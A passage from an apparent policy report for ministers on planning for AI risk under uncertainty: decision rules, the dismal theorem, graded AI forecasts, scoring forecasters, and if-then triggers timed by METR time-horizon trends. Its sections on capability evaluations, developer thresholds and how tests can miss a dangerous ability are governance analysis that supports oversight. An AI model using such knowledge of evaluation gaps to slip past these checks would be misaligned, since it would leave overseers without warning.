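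The new option does change what ministers might miss, and it is reasonable to argue that regret should reflect that. The minimal plan is still not a good choice, because another plan has a lower expected loss at every probability of fast progress: the hospital plan below about 42%, and the staged plan above about 5%. Ministers who use minimax regret should at least check whether it has led them to such a plan, and whether the choice changes when they add or remove a doubtful option.

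### The dismal theorem

Expected loss does not have the problem with extra options, but it has trouble with very large harms. In the example, multiplying the harms by a hundred divided the probability needed to justify the full plan by a hundred. Multiplying them by another hundred would reduce that probability to about 1 in 11,500, and larger harms would keep reducing it with no natural limit.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) gives conditions under which the extreme cases outweigh all the others, a result he calls the dismal theorem. The argument starts with the value of an extra unit of future consumption. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/C², so a society reduced to 1% of its present consumption would value it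 10,000 times as highly as people do now. If Y is the natural logarithm of C, this value is proportional to e^(−2Y), which grows exponentially as Y falls.

To value the extra unit in advance, an economist averages e^(−2Y) over the possible values of Y. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread she knows, the probability of terrible outcomes falls faster than e^(−2Y) rises, and the average is finite. But she has to estimate the spread from a limited number of past observations. Under a standard way of allowing for that uncertainty, her distribution for Y becomes a Student-t, which looks much like a bell curve but has fatter tails. The probability in those tails falls only as a power of Y, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite however many observations she has.

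Weitzman avoids concluding that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which makes the average finite. He derives this minimum from a value placed on saving civilisation, similar to the value governments place on saving a life. A value of 100 times annual consumption per person gives a minimum of about 1% of today's consumption. A value of 1,000 times gives about 0.1%, and raises the highest possible value of an extra unit of consumption from about 10,000 to about a million. Nobody knows which value for civilisation is right, and as it grows without limit, so does the result of the calculation. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning that a guess about the very worst outcome can determine the result.

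Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, he points out, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. People don't behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should.

Nordhaus also used data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to estimate how quickly economic disasters become rarer as they get deeper. His estimates of the exponent ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, where a higher number means a thinner tail. Taking 3 as typical, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, well above the 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. He seems to have overstated the gap. His formula needs the exponent of the probability density, but he estimated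 the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is one higher. The threshold should be about 3, or as low as 2.3 for the deepest disasters, which is still above 2 but not by much. A sample of national disasters since 1950 also can't include the collapse of the whole world economy that worried Weitzman.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine studies. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objected that if the studies contain independent evidence, combining them should make extreme values less likely, and that averaging would be right only if they all used the same data. Weitzman answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He said most climate scientists would see the studies as rival models, and that even if a 5% chance of extreme warming fell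 to 2%, he would find it disturbing. AI forecasters mostly look at the same public evidence and disagree about how to interpret it, so ministers should be slow to assume that having many forecasts rules out the extremes.

### What a plan can prevent

Nordhaus's most useful point for ministers is that the dismal theorem does not include policies. For example, if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on stopping asteroids.

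One way to check this with the three plans is to leave the original harms as they were and add a catastrophe of 9,900 that happens whenever progress is fast, whichever plan ministers have chosen. The losses under fast progress become 10,001 for the minimal plan, 9,939 for the staged plan and 9,935 for the full plan. The minimal plan does about as badly as in the hundredfold case, but the differences between the plans are the same as in the original table. Minimax regret therefore picks the staged plan again, and so does expected loss for any chance of fast progress from about 5% to 87%. The full plan won in the hundredfold case only because it was assumed to prevent 95% of an enormous harm. A small team of specialists might well prevent that much of the harm from an attack on hospitals, but this would be much harder to believe if an AI had taken control of a country's army.

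Large preparations can also cause large harms. Suppose that in the hundredfold case there is a 1% chance that the full plan will cause a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000, perhaps because a rival government mistakes it for preparation for an attack and rushes out an unsafe system. This adds 100 to the plan's expected loss. Ministers should then prefer the full plan to the staged plan only if the chance of fast progress is above 4.2%, instead of 0.9%. An analyst who counts small chances of disaster on only one side of the comparison can make either plan look better.

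Nordhaus suggests another check, illustrated with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might start with earthquakes expected at least once a century and find that buildings should stand 100 metres from the fault. They then include rarer earthquakes, down to once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the remote cases don't matter. If it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the rarest earthquakes determine the rule, and there may be no best distance.

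Ministers could do the same with AI scenarios by lowering the minimum probability in steps and checking whether their plan changes. If the plan stops changing, they don't need to argue about the remaining scenarios. If it keeps growing, setting a fixed minimum will stop it, but the plan will then depend on the minimum they chose. Weitzman raises this objection to every method of excluding extreme outcomes. He recommends that economists try many assumptions about the worst outcomes and tell policymakers when the answer depends on those assumptions.

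Nordhaus did not find that climate change met the theorem's conditions, but he thought other dangers deserved attention, such as financial crises, asteroids and "robotic enslavement". For dangers of that size, ordinary forecasting errors have large consequences. In the hundredfold case, Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecaster, who never gives a figure below 1%, would recommend the full plan against every hazard. But in this example ministers need the probability of fast AI progress, and they can check forecasters' records on that.

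## Whose AI forecasts have come closer

In the example with developers and critics, the date for the response team depended mainly on whether the developers' forecast deserved well over 10% of the weight. Past forecasts give ministers some evidence on that, because many predictions made about AI between 2022 and 2025 can now be checked against what happened.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd scored his own forecasts along with those of superforecasters, AI researchers, the public and the heads of AI companies. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Researchers came closer but also underestimated it. Company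 leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and forecast scores on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems. He forecast higher scores than most of the panel, but models passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. By September 2026 they had almost reached the 97% he expected in 2030. The panel's experts forecast scores less accurately on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached their median forecast for the end of 2030 soon after the survey closed.

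A different group of 421 people, whose survey forecasts Epoch AI analysed, predicted the 2025 test scores much more accurately. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 41% | Epoch AI |
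| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2030 | 33% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Cybench, a test of hacking, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 81% | Epoch AI |
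| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30 billion | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he did not know whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Other forecasters still underestimated progress after that. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions its author made in mid-January 2026, one of which already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

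Nearly everyone underestimated AI in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Murphy and colleagues found the panel's median expert more optimistic in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard test questions and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

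These results count against forecasts of slow progress on tests, but they are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the 2025 results only slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, and the difference could easily be chance.

### The 2022 tournament

The forecasting tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction also included shorter-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI developments that later occurred.

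| What happened | Experts gave it | Superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The AI experts were closer every time, but this may not reflect better judgement in general. On climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic, the climate experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less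 accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's typical member beat two very simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen, so the simple methods had an advantage. Still, a minister should probably ask any adviser who departs from the trend to explain why.

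### How AI 2027 has held up

The scenario AI 2027 contained enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. Later data raised the estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI sped up software research less than they had expected.

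The grade depends a good deal on the method of calculation. Averaging by type of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. One graph in the original forecast was also wrong. The length of coding task that AI models can complete grew at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace the forecasting model should have shown. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower overall figure.

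Forecasters at FutureSearch had studied the same models before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. The scenario's authors moved towards that view during 2025 and moved back early in 2026. A year after publication, the FutureSearch forecasters thought many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

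Lifland, Halstead and colleagues have since made the opposite error, forecasting slower progress than occurred. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI itself was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 forecast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that during 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI. METR's estimate is uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would be unsurprising, so the model may have been less wrong than it looks. But the group's forecast for 2027 should still have wide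 error bars, because its forecasts were too fast for 2025 and too slow for 2026.

### The promises of company leaders

Todd judges company leaders fairly kindly, but this verdict is harder to check than his verdict on the forecasters because leaders seldom give probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026, this anonymous website had graded five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the four were predictions by heads of AI companies about what would happen by the end of 2025: Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce.

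The site collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than typical ones, and five is a very small sample. It also counts predictions that come true late as misses, while Todd's rule of thumb allows up to a year of extra delay. A prediction that comes true a few months late is still a useful warning for a response team that takes two years to build.

If the same stretching worked for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Nobody has tested the rule over such a long period, and a leader who is right about his company's next two models may know little more than an outsider about later ones.

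### Capability and its effects

Measures of AI's effects have moved more slowly than test scores. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress by October. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

In an interview the following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. It is also possible that Anthropic is speeding up while Google is not.

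About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, and that share has not risen. Todd accepts that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

Critics who expected AI capability to improve slowly were therefore wrong about the past 18 months. Those who expect its effects to come slowly, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have done better so far. But Todd and most other forecasters also expected little change in GDP or jobs by now, so that result gives ministers no reason to trust one side more.

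Revenue is the clearest evidence against those who doubted AI's effects, since customers are paying far more for AI than even enthusiasts expected. But scores for revenue forecasts can change quickly. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name, put AI revenue well behind the essay's rough figure of $100 billion, citing spring 2026 rates of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 to $20 billion for Anthropic. By July the two companies together had reached $100 billion. Revenue measures what customers spend, though, and McKinsey's result suggests many have yet to earn it back.

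### What forecasters gain

Developers have strong financial reasons to predict rapid progress. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 2026 that self-improving AI was the core investment case for the industry's spending. Google was spending about $200 billion that year on data centres and related equipment, and he admitted that AI revenue could not yet support that spending (鲍, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, reports both remarks). If investors stopped believing the forecast, developers would find it much harder to pay for the data centres.

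Some people treat the spending as independent evidence that AGI is near, since companies are risking their own money. Sarma and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, because the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it doubts that AGI is close. People with stakes in AI companies may also want to move prices in prediction markets, and this is easier on questions about distant events because few people trade on them.

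Developers can also gain from low estimates of danger, which make strict regulation less likely. Ministers should therefore be more suspicious when a company predicts great capability and little risk than when it predicts great capability and great risk. DeepMind's October finding is harder to interpret because it was unhelpful to anyone pitching self-improving AI to investors, but reassuring to a regulator worried about it.

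Guessing at companies' motives can make forecasts worse. Some of the 421 forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Companies reported the scores anyway, which was one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters made a similar mistake about biological and chemical weapons.

Critics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting the industry's claims. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and shorter timelines make the case for a pause more urgent. Todd writes a newsletter about AGI, which would have fewer readers if AGI seemed a century away. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and its *Not So Fast* disputes a claim that AI models now match superforecasters. The objection is still reasonable, because the claim relies on comparing new models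 with forecasts that people made in 2024.

None of these interests shows that a forecast is wrong. A minister can learn more from the direction and size of each person's past errors than from guessing their motives, if there are enough past forecasts to check.

### Turning a record into weights

Counting hits is a poor way to compare forecasters. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be very good if the report had given each prediction a 20% chance, but very poor if it had given each one 90%.

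A better method scores probabilities, using a rule that rewards honesty. Such a rule is called proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, and the penalty is the squared distance between q and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If the penalty were the plain distance instead, someone who believed 30% would do best by reporting zero.

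The squared penalty can understate the difference between forecasters when probabilities are small. For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' penalty is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, even though the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It leads directly to weights through Bayes' rule, in which the odds of trusting one forecaster over another are multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result.

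Suppose ministers began by trusting the tournament's two groups equally. If the four AI questions were independent, the experts' combined probability for the actual results would be about 65 times the superforecasters', and the experts would get 98% of the weight. But all four questions depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so anyone who was wrong about that would probably miss them all. If ministers instead counted the four as a single question and used the geometric mean of the ratios, 2.8 to 1, the experts would get 74% of the weight. The right weight is probably between the two, and nearer 74%.

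The response team's planning date depends less on whose forecasts have come closer. Ministers who began with equal trust in developers and critics would cut the developers' weight to 10% only if critics had done nine times better by this measure. On capability, the critics who expected slow progress have done worse. Even ministers who began with 10% on the developers would move to 25% after evidence that favoured the developers by 3 to 1. At that weight, the best date in the example is year 2.6 if being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early.

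Ministers can also pool forecasts. In the tournament, the median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Pooling cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction, as nearly everyone was about mathematics. The pooled forecasts were no more accurate than the simple trend, so ministers could add the trend to the pool as another forecast.

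A smaller pool of forecasters can do better than a larger one. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but a team of all 274 scored about 12 points below. Ministers should use past scores to choose which forecasters to include before averaging their forecasts.

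### From test scores to harm

People who forecast AI test scores well are not necessarily good judges of danger. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk. The most and least accurate forecasters were about equally worried, so ministers can't use the tournament to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

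The gap is narrower for some dangers than for others. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, so the underestimate there is fairly relevant to a team that will defend hospitals. But the tasks cover only some of the steps in a real attack, so a high score makes such an attack more plausible but does not measure how often it would work.

The 421 forecasters gave a median 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 can. However, the forecast was about how a company would rate its own product, so it could come true without anyone making a weapon. OpenAI first raised the level as a precaution.

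Ministers should therefore judge how much weight to give each adviser separately for each part of the decision. Developers and others who predicted rapid progress have earned more influence over the estimated arrival date. Hospital managers and people who investigate real attacks know more about how much damage each year without a team would cause, so they should have more influence over that estimate. An adviser who was badly wrong about FrontierMath might still be right about how quickly a hospital can restore its systems from backups.

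AI forecasters may eventually help with both parts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. He adds that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Ministers most need to ask questions of that kind, because the value of a response team depends on how much harm would happen with it and without it.

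### Questions that would change the weights

A new result should change the weight given to each side only if the two sides gave it clearly different probabilities. In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The odds favoring the experts over the superforecasters should rise ninefold if he does and fall by only about 8% if he doesn't. Either way, the answer may come after the response team should have been ready.

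A much better question is whether AI can replace a leading company's researchers by the end of 2027. Suppose one side gives a yes 60% and the other 5%, and ministers begin with equal trust in both. A yes would raise the first side's weight to 92%, and a no would lower it to 30%. Both are far above 10%, so neither answer would justify delaying the response team at a ratio of 9 to 1. But the answer would change the best date for a licensing law that is as bad to have a year early as a year late. If the first side held the developers' forecast in the example and the second held the critics', that date would be about year 3 after a yes and year 16 after a no.

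To judge that question fairly, outsiders would need regular figures on how much of the research AI is doing. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to track this in a standard way, but they expect that each company will be reluctant to be the only one to share its results, because it fears competitors and regulators. Without such figures, ministers would have to choose between Google's account of its own progress and METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress.

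Ministers could ask both sides to forecast harm by predicting the results of supervised tests. They could ask whether a model will break into a working copy of a hospital network within a week, or whether novices with a model's help will complete harmless laboratory tasks that novices with only a search engine can't. They should also ask how many real hospital attacks next year will involve a model acting without human direction. Few people have made checkable forecasts on questions like these, so even one year of results could do more than another round of mathematics scores to change how much weight each side's forecasts get.

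## Whether preparations can wait for evidence

Tests on a copy of a hospital network would give ministers better evidence than they have now, but a response team takes two years to build, so the results could come too late to use. Ministers could get around this by preparing in stages. They would start some parts immediately and leave the rest until an agreed observation, called a trigger, shows that they are needed. If this worked for every preparation, it would hardly matter whether developers or critics had the better forecast.

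### If-then commitments and adaptive pathways

The simplest version is an if-then commitment, under which a specified measure must follow if a test finds a dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests as tripwires rather than forecasts, because the commitment specifies who will act and how without predicting when. AI developers have adopted such commitments voluntarily, although the idea was originally meant for governments.

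For the response team, ministers would first choose the trigger, perhaps a model breaking into a working copy of a hospital network within a week and without human help. They would then name the body that runs the test, set how often it runs, and decide what happens if a model meets the trigger. For example, the Treasury might have to release money for thirty more specialists within a month. Ministers would also need a rule for unclear results. Anthropic and OpenAI have already used one, adding safeguards when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous.

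Dutch flood planners combine such steps into "adaptive pathways". They work out how much sea-level rise each defence can handle and list what could replace it. They build a defence that is adequate for now and keeps later options open, for example by leaving land free to widen a dike. They monitor the sea level and start the next defence early enough to finish it before the old one fails. Ministers could similarly begin with emergency contacts and a small core team, and enlarge the team when models pass the hospital test.

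Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends if-then controls for public bodies, with reviews every three or six months. The framework is meant to remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. Xavier synthesized it from other people's work and did not test it.

### Warning time and lead time

Waiting for a trigger works only if the warning time, which is the time between the trigger and the danger, is longer than the lead time. The lead time includes the time needed to confirm the result and approve the funding. If that takes four months, a team that takes two years to build needs more than 28 months of warning.

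If an AI capability doubles at a steady rate, ministers can calculate the warning time:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / trigger level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. A trigger set at an eighth of the dangerous level gives three doublings of warning, which could take two years or less than one year.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure with a fairly steady trend. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes skilled people when the curve gives the model a 50% chance of completing it.

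A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't mean it can work alone for 27 hours. Its success rate on individual 27-hour tasks can also be well above or below half. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

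Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) reports that data for 2019 to 2025 gave a longer doubling time of about seven months. The table extends both rates from 27 hours. Its threshold for when models could cause a serious incident, 2,000 hours or about a year of one person's work, is purely illustrative.

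| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over the team's two-year lead time | About 100 times | About 11 times |
| Horizon after two years | About 2,700 hours | About 290 hours |
| The same in 40-hour weeks | 68 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Time until 2,000 hours | 22 months | 43 months |
| Latest trigger that gives two years of warning | 20 hours | 186 hours |

At the faster rate, a team that ministers approved today would be almost two months late, and models have already passed the last trigger that would have left enough time. At the slower rate, ministers could wait another 19 months before approving the team. A trigger at 100 hours would give 30 months of warning at the slower rate but less than 16 at the faster one, even though it would look equally cautious at both.

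This calculation is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether either rate will last two years. Nor does anyone know what horizon a model would need to shut down a hospital. METR would also struggle to measure a 2,700-hour horizon, since it would have to pay people to work on single tasks for more than a year. It had warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR has since added longer tasks, but the times humans need for them are mostly estimates.

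Errors in the horizon affect the amount of warning less than errors in the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the faster growth rate, an error of that size adds or removes just over four months of warning, while switching to the slower rate adds 21 months. The analysis could not check whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

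Critics object that real work is much harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal company data to check estimates, based on METR's chart, of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

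A 33-fold gap would give ministers only about 18 extra months if ability at real work also doubled every 3.6 months. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied. If that continues, ministers will have considerably more warning. But hacking resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack has worked. Criminals also need far less reliability than employers do, since they can attack a thousand hospitals and profit from one success.

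### When the warning comes late or not at all

A trigger also depends on warning signs appearing before the danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes three cases. In the intended case, a model shows a weaker "precursor" ability, such as completing separate stages of an attack, long before any model can carry out the whole attack. In another, the gap is so short that the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. In the worst case, the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, so there is no warning.

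Better tools can quickly raise a model's test score past the level at which a government plans to act. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in an early test. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A government planning to act at 50% would have concluded from the early test that it still had time, although the model could already score well above 50%.

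In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading AI research projects lasting several weeks. Ministers should expect that deciding whether a trigger has been met will often require this kind of judgement.

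They should also test often. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between annual tests and roughly threefold between half-yearly ones. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, and want governments to track several indicators continuously.

The forecast warning time can shrink faster than time passes. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, had moved their forecast to 2027. Under the August forecast, a minister could have waited four months before starting to build a team that would take two years to put in place. Less than three months later, under the new forecast, she was already at least ten months short.

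### How triggers have fared

Sarma and colleagues point out that government policy did not change dramatically after any single AI milestone, even as AI passed professional exams, beat tests that researchers had designed to stay difficult for years, and spread quickly among consumers. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about a threshold's importance when AI reaches it. They therefore advise using milestones to reassess a plan, not to start an automatic response.

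One of their examples is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. If METR's trend continued, the horizon would reach two working weeks in less than six months. If ministers waited until then to approve the response team, it would be ready around mid-2029.

Their warning is reasonable, but few governments had tied money or a decision to the earlier milestones, so the record is weak evidence about triggers that would release funds. AI developers' thresholds provide a better test because developers have tied safeguards to them. Mengesha and colleagues report that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Developers can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.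 A company should change a threshold when it learns more about the danger, but it could also do so to avoid an inconvenient result.

Competition also makes these commitments harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its if-then commitments. The new version made the company's willingness to delay development depend partly on its position relative to its rivals. A sensible argument for this condition is that holding back a model may protect nobody if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous one. But if every developer adopted the same condition, each could cite the others as a reason to continue.

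In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to the company's share prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. So a commitment designed to avoid forecasting relied on a forecast. That is probably the safer way to use a threshold, because acting before a model crosses it adds warning time.

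The announcement may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, almost four months before the November announcement.

Outsiders would have found this hard to discover. METR had access to extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Ministers who want to use such a threshold as a trigger would need their own access to the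 evidence and a rule for what to do when experts who have seen it disagree.

Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

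Slowing AI development lengthens the warning time for every preparation. In the earlier example, increasing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months would move the 2,000-hour level from 22 months away to 45. Pausing releases does less. It keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but someone could still steal the model from the company, and competitors can continue developing theirs.

### What current rules require

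Legislators have started to turn some of the developers' voluntary practices into rules. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are binding laws for large developers.

| Rule | Forecasts | Safety margins | First report of a serious incident |
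|---|---|---|---|
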